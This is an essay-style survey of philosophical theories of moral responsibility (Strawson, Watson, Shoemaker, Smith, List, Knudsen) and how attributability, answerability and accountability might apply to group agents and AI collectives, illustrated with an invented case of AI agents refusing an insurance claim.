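# Attributability, answerability and accountability of AI collectives

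## Moral responsibility, group agents and AI collectives

Attributability, answerability and accountability are three relations an agent can have to its actions. An action is attributable to an agent if it expresses the agent's character or values. An agent is answerable for an action if others can properly ask it to justify the action by its reasons. It is accountable if it is open to resentment or sanction for failing to meet its obligations to others. Some philosophers hold that moral responsibility consists of these three relations and that an agent can have one without the others; their opponents think these are different names for a single relation. Philosophers first drew the distinction for individual people and have since applied it to human groups and to single machines. A group of AI agents that makes decisions together has features of both human groups and single machines. Asking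 whether it can have each of the three relations therefore requires combining two bodies of research that have mostly been separate.

### Causing harm and being responsible for it

Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. Worn brakes can be responsible for a crash in the sense that they caused it, but nobody thinks the brakes did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates the difference with two cases. A young child can cause an outcome but is not yet a responsible agent, because she lacks the capacities that make someone a candidate for praise or blame. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has those capacities, but she may not be to blame if she had no reason to expect an explosion.

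Being responsible also differs from being held responsible. To judge that someone is responsible is to credit them with certain capacities and to see what they did as an exercise of those capacities. To hold someone responsible is to respond in the ways that this judgment makes appropriate, usually with praise or blame. People sometimes hold things responsible that plainly are not, as a man does, in a way, when he swears at a printer. This mistake is much easier to make with machines that apologise and explain themselves.

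### Resentment and the two stances

Much current work on holding people responsible starts from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson's stated topic was whether blame could survive if determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything people do, were true. He approached it by looking at what people feel when they deal with one another. If somebody treads on another person's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt would normally provoke real resentment. Similarly, a benefit calls for gratitude if someone meant to confer it, but not if it was a by-product of some other plan.

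Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for responses like these, which treat their target as a participant in moral life. They include the resentment and gratitude of those directly affected, the indignation people feel on behalf of others, and the guilt they feel about their own conduct. In Strawson's view, people demand a reasonable degree of goodwill or regard from one another, and all of these attitudes are reactions to signs that it is present or missing.

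Philosophers now distinguish two kinds of plea that can dispel resentment, excuses and exemptions, labels that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Gary Watson. An excuse, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", concerns the particular injury. It suggests that the person showed no ill will this time, though others may still demand regard from him. An exemption, such as "He's only a child", concerns the agent and suggests that it was inappropriate to demand regard from him in the first place.

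People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, or objective stance, towards an exempt agent. They see the agent as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". This stance can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. On Strawson's view, one can talk to such a person, or negotiate with him, but only pretend to reason with him. The opposite is the participant stance, in which people quarrel, argue, take offence and make up. The two are not strictly exclusive, since people can also view a normal adult objectively for a while, as a relief from the strain of involvement, for reasons of policy, or out of curiosity.

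An engineer debugging an AI system rightly takes the objective stance. A customer who writes an angry letter to the same system has slipped into the participant stance, and it is less clear whether that is appropriate. Strawson wrote about human beings, so neither his demand for goodwill nor his list of exemptions was designed for this case. Philosophers have also long disagreed about what his account implies. On one reading, the practice of holding people responsible comes first, and being responsible is just having a place in that practice. If so, a society that routinely resented AI systems would thereby make them responsible, which is hard to believe. Long before anyone applied this worry to machines, critics objected that the reading seems to put a community's practices beyond criticism simply because the community has them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay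 Wallace replies that facts about responsibility do depend on the practice, but that a commitment to fairness is central to it. On this view, some targets of blame can be unfair or unsuitable, however often people blame them.

### What makes a group an agent

People resent banks, ministries and airlines as well as one another. Whether such organisations are proper targets of resentment depends partly on whether a group can be an agent in its own right. Recent writers on AI tend to borrow their account of group agents from *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) restates the book's definition of an agent in a form meant to cover people, animals, machines and groups. An intentional agent has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs"), and motivational states, which encode how it would like things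 to be (its goals). It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. An airline that forecasts demand, aims for a certain profit and buys or grounds aircraft accordingly seems to meet this definition.

List accepts that even a thermostat is an intentional agent, because it registers the actual temperature, has a target temperature, and controls the heating to bring the room to that target. Intentional agents range from the very basic to the extremely complex, and being one is not enough to be a moral agent. For an agent to be fit to be held responsible, List requires much more, above all the capacity to make moral judgments and be guided by them.

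A group agent is a group that has beliefs and goals of its own, beyond what its members separately believe and want, and acts on them. Many groups fail even this low test. List imagines a freak accident in which pedestrians happen to converge on a town centre, a stampede starts and people get hurt. The crowd caused the injuries, but it was an aggregate, a set of interacting agents with no beliefs or goals at the level of the whole. Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs share a plan, and workers on strike may share a cause, but an observer can explain everything they do by looking at the individuals.

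List argues that some groups pass because social science can't do without the assumption that they do. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit based on beliefs about their market, and theorists of international relations do much the same with states. If explaining a thing's behaviour requires ascribing some property to it, that is a provisional reason to think it really has the property. Physicists reason this way about forces. The argument is weakest in its claim that explaining a group's behaviour requires ascribing beliefs and goals to the group itself. Anthony Quinton held that talk of what a group believes is only a roundabout way of talking about its members. List partly concedes this for a group as loosely organised as the industrial working class, but not for firms or courts.

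Manuel Velasquez raised a harder objection, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) calls the strongest sustained one. He argued that corporate actions always originate in the members. In his view, only individuals literally have intentions, because only they have conscious minds, and a corporation has intentions merely "as if". Velasquez was writing about companies made up of people. If the members are AI systems without conscious minds, his argument implies that nothing in the group literally has intentions, and anyone looking for their source has to look outside the group, to the people who built or run it. This conclusion depends on his premise about consciousness, which List need not accept because his definition does not mention consciousness.

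A newer approach sets aside the question of inner states. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The simplest example is a learning system in which an "actor" picks actions that a "critic" rates highly, while the critic aims only to make its ratings accurate. Neither part aims at the real reward, but the system as a whole behaves as though it did. Because anything counts as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, the paper also defines a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour has to change in at least some circumstances. It then measures how far different voting mechanisms turn a set of voters into one agent, which makes collective agency a matter of degree. The paper doesn't claim that predictability is all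 there is to agency. List also thinks there is more to it, since he treats successful prediction as good evidence that a group meets the three conditions, but holds that meeting them is what makes it an agent.

The dispute has practical stakes. In the standard illustration, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, yet no individual was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. List warns against inferring from the gap alone that the company itself must have been responsible. A gap can be unwelcome even if there is no group agent able to fill it, and some harms, such as those caused by a stampede, may leave nobody to hold responsible.

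### From corporations to AI collectives

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that corporations and AI systems pose much the same problem. Both are goal-directed agents other than individual human beings, both can do serious harm, and in both cases the people involved may not together bear full responsibility for it. List treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with social rather than electronic "hardware". He acknowledges that the parallel is limited, because people make up a corporation and what it does depends on what they do, whereas the designers of an AI system merely create it and set it going. The parallel alone does not show that corporations or AI systems can be responsible. Fourie lists the moral agency of non-human collectives as contested, and some philosophers reject it for both robots and corporations.

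An AI collective here means several AI agents organised to make joint decisions or carry out joint tasks, with or without human members. It combines electronic hardware, in its AI members, with social hardware, in its organisation. A collective in this sense may or may not be a group agent. Three translation agents that each translate a third of a document and combine the results carry out a joint task, but they may have no beliefs or desires as a group. By contrast, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the prospect of fully automated corporations with beliefs and goals distinct from those of their member agents. Such groups could be designed, or could emerge unplanned from a market in AI services.

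Some collectives consist entirely of AIs, and others also include humans. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox expects mixed groups to become common, and imagines a future Boeing in which artificial agents work as engineers, quality inspectors and managers alongside people. He doubts that we can often set the machines aside and treat the human members as the real group agent. A company's left-handed employees are not a separate group agent, because nothing coordinates them apart from the company as a whole, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI would not change that. The mixed group may therefore be the only group agent. Human members still matter to the case for blaming it because, in his view, they can give the group a grasp of moral matters that its AI members lack.

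### The claims case

The following case is invented, but its setting is ordinary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes the growing use of AI to review health insurance claims. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI to approve certain services in advance. According to the article, officials say that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients complain of delays and red tape.

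In the invented case, an insurer hands requests for treatment to five AI agents. Three assessors each read the patient's file and the policy terms, then vote. A coordinator combines the votes into one decision, using a rule whose result may match none of the assessors' own decisions. The fifth agent writes to the patient with the decision and a reason for it. The insurer's staff chose the agents and wrote the rule, and they can change the rule or switch everything off, but no staff member looks at a file before the letter goes out. The claims collective is therefore all-AI, although the company that runs it includes people.

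A doctor requests a treatment that the patient needs and the policy covers. The collective refuses it, and the patient's condition worsens in a way that the treatment would have prevented.

The collective plainly helped to cause that harm. The insurer and its staff may well be responsible too, since List allows that people can bear responsibility for operating, authorising or designing an AI system, and somebody at the insurer did each of these things. Three questions about the collective itself remain. Does the refusal express the collective, as a callous remark expresses a callous person, or did the collective merely produce it, as a faulty till produces a wrong total? If the patient asks why, can the collective justify the refusal with its own reasons, or can it only produce another letter? Would it make sense for her to blame the collective, or for a regulator to penalise it as well as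 the insurer?

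## Three relations of responsibility, and the case that there is only one

The three-part theory grew out of a disagreement over whether judging someone's character is a way of holding them responsible. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), the philosopher Susan Wolf criticised what she called real self views, on which people are responsible for whatever actions express their deepest values. According to Shoemaker's survey *Responsibility* (2020), she thought such views made blaming a person too much like blaming a bent axle for the noise a car makes. Blaming the axle only identifies the cause of the noise, whereas Wolf thought real blame goes deeper and requires the person blamed to have an ability that some people lack. In an earlier paper, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she imagined JoJo, whose father, an evil dictator, brings him up to be the same kind of sadist.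 JoJo tortures his subjects, wants to torture them, and is happy to be a man who wants this, so his cruelty fully expresses his real self. But his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with it, and Wolf concluded that it may be unfair to hold him responsible.

Gary Watson answered her in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996). He agreed that responsibility involves more than tracing an action to someone's values, but denied that this part is superficial. When we call an action cowardly or generous, we appraise the agent's vices and virtues as they show in what she thinks and does. Watson called this aretaic appraisal, after the Greek word for excellence. It concerns what he called the agent's "fundamental evaluative orientation", something an axle lacks and that matters a great deal to the people who have to live with her. Watson named this face of responsibility attributability.

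The other face, accountability, involves at least two parties, because people demand certain conduct from one another and respond adversely when they don't get it. Adverse treatment can harm its target, so it has to be fair, and it is fair only under conditions that appraising someone's character doesn't require. The main one, according to Levy (2005) in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, is that the agent had a reasonable opportunity to avoid breaking the standard. The opportunity can be indirect. A doctor who harms patients because she lacks the skill to do better is still accountable if she knew what the job required and could have turned it down. Watson could therefore accept much of what Wolf says about JoJo. The cruelty is attributable to JoJo, and people may rightly think him a monster, but it may be unfair to hold him to account if he never had a real chance to learn better.

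On Watson's account of the two faces of responsibility, others can hold someone accountable only for what is attributable to him, so there can be attributability without accountability but not the reverse. He later apologised for the word "faces", which he thought had misled people. He had wanted to distinguish between kinds of response to what people do. According to *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* (Luvisotto, 2022), later writers often took his two terms as names for competing theories, especially after Levy's article, although Watson had meant two kinds of responsibility.

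### Shoemaker's third relation

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that there are three kinds of responsibility, rather than two. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of responsibility holds that people are open to moral assessment for attitudes that respond, at least in a rational person, to judgments about what there is reason to think or do. Shoemaker objected that this theory conflates attributability with answerability and misses the importance of a third relation, accountability.

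Smith (2012) quotes Shoemaker's (2011) definitions in a reply that is also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. An attitude or action is attributable to someone if it comes from the features that explain her motives in moral matters and make her who she is, whether or not she endorses those features or even knows about them. She is answerable if others can assess, and respond to, the reasons she takes to justify what she did. They may think less of her as a reasoner, or deal with her differently in future, but they do not penalise her. She is accountable if others can hold her to account for flouting the demands that define their relationship. For Shoemaker, holding her to account "is precisely to sanction that person", for example by expressing resentment, shaming her publicly or doing something more damaging.

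Shoemaker (2015), in *Responsibility From the Margins*, kept the three names but changed the theory behind them. He kept Strawson's focus on good and ill will, which philosophers call quality of will, but argued that the phrase covers three things people care about: others' character, others' judgment in particular cases, and how others regard them. Each depends on a different capacity and evokes a different pair of emotions.

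| Relation | What others assess | Capacity the agent needs | Fitting responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Cares (emotional dispositions) and commitments (stances on what has value) | Admiration or disdain |
| Answerability | Judgment | Weighing the reasons for an action against the reasons for not doing it | Approval or disapproval; in the agent herself, pride or regret |
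| Accountability | Regard for others | Empathy: seeing reasons in another person's point of view, or feeling what she feels | Gratitude or anger |

Suppose a human clerk, rather than the claims collective, had refused the patient's treatment. The patient might disdain him if the refusal came from a contempt for sick people that affects everything he does. She might disapprove of his judgment if he let a trivial gap in the paperwork outweigh her doctor's opinion. Or she might be angry because he gave no thought to what the refusal would do to her. A single refusal can merit all three responses, but a kind and attentive clerk who weighs evidence badly seems to merit only disapproval.

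The emotions also motivate different behaviour, as Bennett (2018) sets out in *Shoemaker on Sentiments and Quality of Will*. Disdain makes people want to be superior to its target. Regret inclines them to revise the judgment they acted on. Anger leads them to protest, or to seek recognition from the person who slighted them.

This last point is the biggest change since 2011. Accountability had meant liability to sanction, and now it means being a fitting target of anger, which has a different aim. Talbert (2016), in a review also called *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that the anger Shoemaker has in mind demands acknowledgment, which requires the offender to take up the victim's point of view and appreciate what he has done to her. That may be painful for him, but pain is not the anger's purpose. The change also resolves something Smith had found unclear in the earlier version,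 which defined accountability partly by liability to sanctions and partly by the kind of demand the agent had broken. Those two tests can give different results when resentment is not expressed. Defining accountability as openness to "resentment or sanction" therefore combines two ideas that Shoemaker later separated.

Answerability changed as well. The question was roughly "Why did you do that?" in 2011, but by 2015 it had become "Why did you do that instead of not doing it?" To be answerable in the newer sense, an agent must be able to see the considerations against what it did as reasons too. At least when those considerations are moral, this is a form of moral competence, the ability to recognise moral reasons as reasons and act on them.

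### Cases meant to pull the relations apart

Shoemaker calls his three types of responsibility "fully independent", meaning that none requires any other. This claim goes well beyond Watson's. To establish it, he has to show that each type can occur without each of the other two. That takes six examples, and he offered all six between 2011 and 2015.

The mother of a serial killer might judge that her son is a worthless human being, yet be unable to stop caring about him. Shoemaker argued in 2011 that her care isn't based on the kind of reasons that could justify it, so asking her to justify it would be pointless. But the care is plainly hers, and it reveals a good deal about who she is. He described his own deepest emotional commitments in the same way. If he is right, these attitudes are attributable to people who are not answerable for them.

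Acting out of character is supposed to work in the opposite direction. Bennett imagines quarrelling with his daughter about her staying out late, seeing an urgent email on his phone about a damning problem with his work, and telling her to get the hell out. His outburst comes from an unlucky combination of circumstances, not from his lasting character. On Shoemaker's theory, such an action can make someone a fitting target of anger but not of disdain, because a passing whim can show a lack of regard without revealing anything about character. Talbert notes that Shoemaker makes a similar point about answerability, so the whim is meant to provide examples of two of the six combinations.

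Bennett uses the example to challenge Shoemaker. He supposes that the outburst does not reveal any lack of regard either, and suggests that the daughter could still hold her father responsible because she has a right that he never treat her like that. She would then be holding him responsible for the intentional act itself, whatever quality of will lay behind it, and three kinds of responsibility may be too few. Bennett does not endorse this view, but he presents it as coherent and asks what argument Shoemaker has against it, since the book mostly takes the focus on quality of will for granted. He finds the pluralism appealing but thinks the division into exactly three is "too cut-and-dried". Bennett acknowledges that a defender of Shoemaker could reply that even a momentary insult shows a momentary lack of regard. It is hard to tell from the example whether that really explains the daughter's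 complaint.

The psychopath is Shoemaker's main example of attributability on its own. A psychopath can have a cruel character, and disdain for it is fitting. But if he can't see another person's pain as a reason against hurting them, he never judged that other reasons outweighed it. He then isn't answerable, because he can't say why he hurt someone instead of leaving them alone, and he can't properly regret the choice. He isn't accountable either, because his impaired empathy prevents him from doing what someone angry at him would demand.

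Talbert doubts both conclusions. He points out that when people call someone cruel, they usually disapprove of him partly for the judgments he tends to make. Shoemaker can reply that anyone may use the word "disapproval" as they like, and that his theory concerns the particular emotion that responds to competent judgment. This reply saves the theory but weakens the evidence for it, because the everyday emotions that were supposed to support it now look less neatly sorted than they do in the table.

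Talbert also thinks that some anger doesn't seek a reply. People are angry at committed Mafiosi and slave-owners whom they never expect to persuade, and at the dead. Shoemaker can say that the Mafioso still has a dormant capacity for empathy. The dead have no capacities, but they may have had them when they did wrong. These examples therefore show that anger can be fitting when there is no prospect of an acknowledgment, but not that it can be fitting towards someone who was never able to give one, which is what Talbert needs for the psychopath. He suggests more directly that unjustifiable cruelty by another intelligent being arouses something like anger whether or not one can reason with that being. This is a plausible description of how people feel, but the dispute is about whether that feeling is a kind of blame.

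In the last two combinations, a person is either answerable or accountable, but not both. Shoemaker suggests that some autistic people can compare reasons well enough to be answerable, but have too much difficulty with empathy to be accountable. He thinks the opposite may hold for some adults with mild intellectual disabilities. Such a person might be poor at weighing considerations, which would make criticism of her moral judgment less than fitting, yet be quite able to feel what she has done when somebody makes her aware of it.

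Both examples depend on empirical claims about what people in these groups can do. The first also depends on what counts as empathy. In Talbert's summary, Shoemaker defines empathy as coming either to see reasons in another person's perspective or to feel what that person feels. Someone who inferred another person's perspective without sharing the feeling, and took it as a source of reasons, would seem to meet the first condition, and would then be accountable.

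Two stories in the 2011 article, about a married couple named George and Martha, illustrate the same division. In Anniversary, Martha drops hints every year about the present she would like, but George misses them and buys her carnations, her least favorite flowers. Eventually she stops hinting and stops looking forward to the day. In Cheating, Martha finds conclusive evidence that George has been having several affairs, and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker said that Martha's blame in Anniversary is private and free of resentment. She is disappointed that George has fallen short of what she hoped the marriage would be. In Cheating, she is openly resentful and wants to sanction him because he has broken one of the basic demands of a marriage. Shoemaker concluded that George is answerable in Anniversary and accountable in Cheating.

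### Smith's case for answerability alone

Angela Smith holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her "rational relations view", a person is responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to her evaluative judgments, which are her assessments, conscious or not, of what counts as a reason for what. Being responsible for something means being open, in principle, to demands to justify it. Smith says "in principle" because there may be nobody in a position to make the demand. The person need not remember her reasons or ever have reflected on them. It is enough that she had them and that others can reasonably expect her to defend them.

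On this theory, people are responsible for more than their deliberate actions. They are also responsible for most of their beliefs, desires and emotions, and for much of what they forget or fail to notice, because these things usually reflect what they take to be important. They are not responsible for their height or heartbeat. We can ask someone to explain why they are short, but not to justify it. Whether an answerable person is also blameworthy depends on whether the action or attitude violates a moral norm.

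Smith first denies that Shoemaker has found anything attributable to a person that the person is not answerable for. A woman who gave her son up for adoption at birth and had no further contact with him would presumably not feel an unshakeable love for him after his crimes. A mother to whom he had never shown any kindness probably wouldn't either. This suggests that the love responds to a shared history, which the mother treats as a reason even if other reasons outweigh it. Smith observes that people can generally say something in defense of their deepest loyalties when they have to.

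Smith admits that this reply is unsatisfying, because she sees no rational way to resolve such cases. Shoemaker suggested to her that psychology might support his position. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often make up justifications for their moral reactions afterwards. Smith answers that a quick reaction can itself contain an unconscious evaluation, and that no experiment has yet shown whether it does.

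Shoemaker also raised the case of a man who fears spiders while sincerely believing that they aren't dangerous. The man is irrational, but he surely has no reason for holding two conflicting attitudes at once, so he seems responsible for his irrationality without being answerable for it. Smith replies that the man is answerable for the fear and for the belief, which together make him irrational, and that there is nothing further for him to be responsible for. Similarly, someone who answers for her contempt for people of other races and her refusal to hire them doesn't have to answer separately for her racism.

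Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, offers another defence of Smith. He borrows the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's example of a petty thief who, when asked why he stole, says "I just felt like it". This is no justification, but the thief accepts that the question applies to what he did, as nobody would if asked to justify a sneezing fit. Such questions can seek information, which the thief can't provide. They can also call on someone to defend an action or disavow it, and the thief can at least admit that his was unjustified. Similarly, the mother can't get rid of her love, but she can say that she has no good reason for it. Hubbs concludes that she is answerable even though she has no answer.

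The mother understands the case against loving her son and can talk about it, but she cannot bring her love into line with it. Shoemaker thinks a demand for reasons makes sense only if reasons support the attitude. Hubbs thinks it is enough for the attitude to be of a kind that calls for reasons. He sees no grounds for denying this except the claim that responsibility requires control, which Smith's theory rejects from the start.

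Smith's second argument is that even if some attitudes are attributable to people who aren't answerable for them, this wouldn't amount to responsibility. Under Shoemaker's 2011 test, a feature is attributable to a person if it helps to explain their motives and attitudes in moral matters. Obsessive-compulsive disorder passes this test. A woman who constantly worries about contamination may be unable to have normal relationships, and others will describe her as compulsive and plan around her. Yet most people don't think she is responsible for her condition or the behaviour it causes. Smith's explanation is that they don't regard her as answerable for either. The same goes for Tourette syndrome and severe depression.

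Smith supports this with the way people use words for character. Suppose someone calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital after a terrible accident, and then learns that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. The natural response is to withdraw the charge. If "coward" only described the psychological source of Joe's behaviour, there would be nothing to withdraw. She infers that aretaic appraisal, which was supposed to stand on its own, already assumes answerability.

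The disorder is awkward for Smith's own theory too. A woman who won't touch a door handle seems to judge, mistakenly, that the handle is dangerous, and Smith makes people answerable for their mistaken judgments. In a footnote she accepts that this is a serious concern and suggests that genuine phobias and similar disorders lack the right rational connection to the person's judgments, but she leaves the details for another occasion. By 2015 Shoemaker also had a reply, which according to Talbert is that merely compulsive behaviour doesn't reflect a person's cares and commitments and so isn't attributable to them. The exception is disorders such as scrupulosity, an obsessive concern with doing right, in which the obsession can agree with the person's own outlook. The objection therefore damages the 2011 definition more than the 2015 one. The change doesn't affect Smith's point about "coward",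 because that point is about what such words assume and doesn't depend on how anyone defines attributability.

Finally, she argues that accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. George is answerable in both stories because what he does reflects his judgments about what matters. In Anniversary he shows that he attaches little importance to his wife's tastes or to the day. In Cheating he flouts the most basic demands of love and fidelity. The second failure is much worse, which is enough to explain why Martha may react more strongly.

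Smith then alters the first story so that Martha loses patience and either starts giving George a tiepin every year to see how he likes it or blurts out resentfully that she doesn't like carnations. By Shoemaker's 2011 description, she is now holding him accountable. But neither George nor his behavior has changed, and it would be strange if her reaction had changed the kind of responsibility he bears.

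In Smith's view, responses such as disappointment, resentment and reproach lie on one continuum, and all of them presuppose answerability. How severe a response should be is a question about the ethics of blaming. It depends on how serious the failure was, on the relationship between the people involved, and perhaps on whether the blamer is in a position to blame. Smith allows that an extreme enough response would require a separate concept. If being responsible meant deserving eternal damnation, the conditions for it would surely be much stricter. She also accepts that legal punishment may have its own conditions, but she counts those as conditions of legal responsibility.

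### What Shoemaker can say in reply

The 2015 theory can explain the altered Anniversary story. George is now accountable because of his poor regard for Martha, which her outburst doesn't create. But this means that Anniversary no longer separates the two relations very well. A man who ignores his wife's hints for years has probably shown poor regard as well as poor judgment, so anger may have been fitting all along.

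A better reply starts from people who seem to be fitting targets of some responses but not others. Smith can explain why one failure merits mild disappointment and another merits fury, because her continuum runs from less to more serious. She has more difficulty explaining why a woman with a mild intellectual disability might be a fitting target of anger for a thoughtless act, but not of disapproval for the judgment behind it. The act is the same, so its seriousness can't account for the difference, but two separate capacities can if she has one and largely lacks the other. Shoemaker argues that his theory best explains this ambivalence towards what he calls marginal agents, while most single-relation theories have left such people out of the responsibility community altogether. He adds that exclusion is morally harmful, because people treated as outside that community often lose recognition,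 respect and emotional engagement as well.

The drawbacks are real, but they don't show that there are three kinds of responsibility. A monist, who thinks there is only one, can avoid excluding people in other ways. She might say that answerability comes in degrees, or that a person can be answerable for some matters and not others. She could also reinterpret the woman's case. On Smith's broad notion of judgment, feeling bad about hurting someone may already be a way of seeing the hurt as a reason. If so, the woman is making the kind of evaluation that answerability requires. Shoemaker asks more of an answerable agent, who must compare reasons for and against. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from this difference over what counts as a judgment, and examples alone are unlikely to resolve it.

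Monists also disagree about which relation is the real one. Levy agrees with Smith that moral responsibility is a single thing, but he requires control and knowledge, and thinks that her kind of theory blurs the difference between being bad and being blameworthy. He cites Phineas Gage, who was sober and hardworking until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, and dissolute and antisocial afterward. Levy calls the later Gage disagreeable but not blameworthy. He also objects to Scanlon's view that people are responsible for a changed character if the change is permanent and they do not reject it, but not if it is temporary. Levy imagines a neuroscientist who alters a man's character for the worse and could still reverse the operation. On Scanlon's view, whether the man is to blame for what he does today would depend on what she does tomorrow, and possibly on whether the tissue she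 removed has been preserved. This is a stronger objection to Scanlon's treatment of temporary changes than to the idea of answerability, but theories that ignore how a person came to have their character still have to explain such cases.

### Whether the dispute is about deserved harm

Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, thinks that many of these debates seem impossible to resolve because the participants are studying different things. Those he calls retributivists believe that moral responsibility is essentially connected to the harm or suffering that wrongdoers deserve. This makes control and free will central, since it seems wrong to say that people deserve to suffer for what they could not help. Those he calls Strawsonians study the emotions through which people manage their relationships, and deny that these are a kind of punishment. Strawson himself does not quite belong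 with them, because he thought that a readiness to accept an offender's suffering was "all of a piece" with the reactive attitudes.

Rudy-Hiller sides with the Strawsonians about resentment. People choose to impose a sanction, but they can't resent someone at will, any more than they can believe something at will. Sanctions also presuppose authority, such as a court has over a defendant or a parent over a child, which moral equals don't have over one another. He proposes to split the field into "retribution studies" and "interpersonal studies". Some philosophers will resist this. He names Randolph Clarke and Michael McKenna among those who hold that being blamed makes people suffer, whatever the blamer intends, so the question of desert returns. Shoemaker (2024), in *The Architecture of Blame and Praise*, takes the opposite side and offers a justification of blame that doesn't appeal to desert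 or free will.

The diagnosis fits the dispute between Levy and Scanlon fairly well. It also explains why many writers on free will grant that there are several kinds of responsibility and then discuss only accountability. But it does not settle the argument between Smith and Shoemaker, because Rudy-Hiller counts both as Strawsonians. He expects Strawsonians to be open to pluralism, since it would be astonishing if every response in human relationships had the same conditions, and he accepts that they will keep debating whether one set of conditions unifies those responses. The answer matters for the claims collective, because the patient has one question to ask about it if Smith is right and three if Shoemaker is.

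Rudy-Hiller's distinction also separates the patient's anger from a regulator's penalty. The patient needs no authority to be angry at the refusal, and her anger can be fitting even if she never imposes any burden on its target. A regulator's penalty is a sanction by a body with power over its target, so it needs its own justification, which a theory of fitting anger does not supply.

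## How the three relations have been applied to groups and to machines

People who have some of the capacities for responsibility but lack others are central to Shoemaker's theory. Groups vary in a similar way, and *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility* (Knudsen 2023) uses the theory to explain why people react to them so differently. Someone may disdain a neo-Nazi march, feel grateful to a group of strangers who rescued a child, and disapprove of a hedge fund that invests in weapons and child labour. Each of these groups lacks something that philosophers usually require of a responsible group. The marchers and the strangers have no procedure for making decisions together, and the hedge fund is blind to moral reasons.

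Knudsen calls such groups aberrant. He contrasts them with fully-formed groups, which have group-level versions of all the capacities of a rational and morally competent person. He proposes that aberrant groups are responsible in some ways and not in others. He thinks most philosophers have assumed that there is only one way to be responsible and that only fully-formed groups qualify, so they have to ignore people's reactions to aberrant groups or reinterpret those reactions as directed at individual members.

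### Three kinds of aberrant group

It makes sense to hold something to a standard only if it can meet that standard. In Knudsen's example, a beetle can't fail at adding two and two, because it can't do arithmetic. He adopts Shoemaker's three standards, which concern character, regard for others and judgment, and matches each with a type of group that can meet it.

Expressive groups, such as mobs, spontaneous uprisings and disorganised rallies, have a largely coherent set of cares or commitments and can show it. They typically have no spokesperson or board. A purely expressive group cannot make decisions or empathise, although its members often can. An action or attitude is attributable to such a group if and only if it expresses the group's culture, Knudsen's word for its whole evaluative outlook. This means that it depends on the group's cares or commitments and is in harmony with them.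 The members need not all feel the same. One marcher may look frightened, another vengeful and a third agitated, and all three moods can be attributable to the rally if they come from hatred of the same minority. The fitting responses to such a group are admiration and disdain.

Interpellated groups are groups that another person's need calls into action. In the standard example, from the philosopher Virginia Held, five strangers in a subway car witness a violent assault. Two or more of them could stop it together without being seriously injured. The five have no leader and no common values, but they can work together and can understand that the victim depends on them. On Knudsen's condition, a group is accountable for an action to the extent that the action shows the group's regard for someone it has the capacity to empathise with. It is fitting to feel gratitude toward the strangers if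 they help and resentment if they do nothing.

Group psychopaths can deliberate, judge and decide, but cannot recognise or respond to moral reasons. Knudsen's examples include Monsanto, Amazon and the SS. A group is answerable for an action if and only if the action results from the group's own capacity for judgment, so that the group could in principle cite, through the relevant members, the reasons that justified the action. The members may be morally competent even if the group is not. For example, soldiers in a paramilitary unit may see what is wrong with an order even though the unit's procedure deals only with how to eliminate the enemy. A company that is a group psychopath may publish its core values, but only as branding. Approval and disapproval are fitting responses to group psychopaths, but resentment is not, because such groups are incapable of regard for anyone.

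Knudsen argues that a group can be answerable for a decision that is not attributable to it, even though bad corporate decisions often come from a toxic culture. In Knudsen's example, the executive body of a charity that is generally committed to helping people in need has a lapse of judgment and awards excessive severance packages to all the leading staff. The charity is answerable for the decision, but people would say that it had betrayed its own values, which makes sense only if the decision did not express them.

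Knudsen counts group psychopaths as answerable, although Shoemaker held that an individual psychopath is not. Knudsen requires the ability to cite one's reasons, while Shoemaker also requires the ability to compare them with opposing reasons. A company that chooses between a cheap supplier and a reliable one passes both tests for that decision. If the company can never treat a worker's injury as a reason against anything, it fails Shoemaker's test when it ignores the injury, though it may still pass Knudsen's.

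The two philosophers nevertheless agree about anger. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, describes the paradox that corporations have the features needed to produce blameworthy actions but lack the capacities for being angrily blamed. He argues that pluralism, which recognizes more than one kind of responsibility, can dissolve the paradox, while theories with only one kind cannot. Whether disapproval without anger counts as blame is a further question.

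### How a group can have capacities of its own

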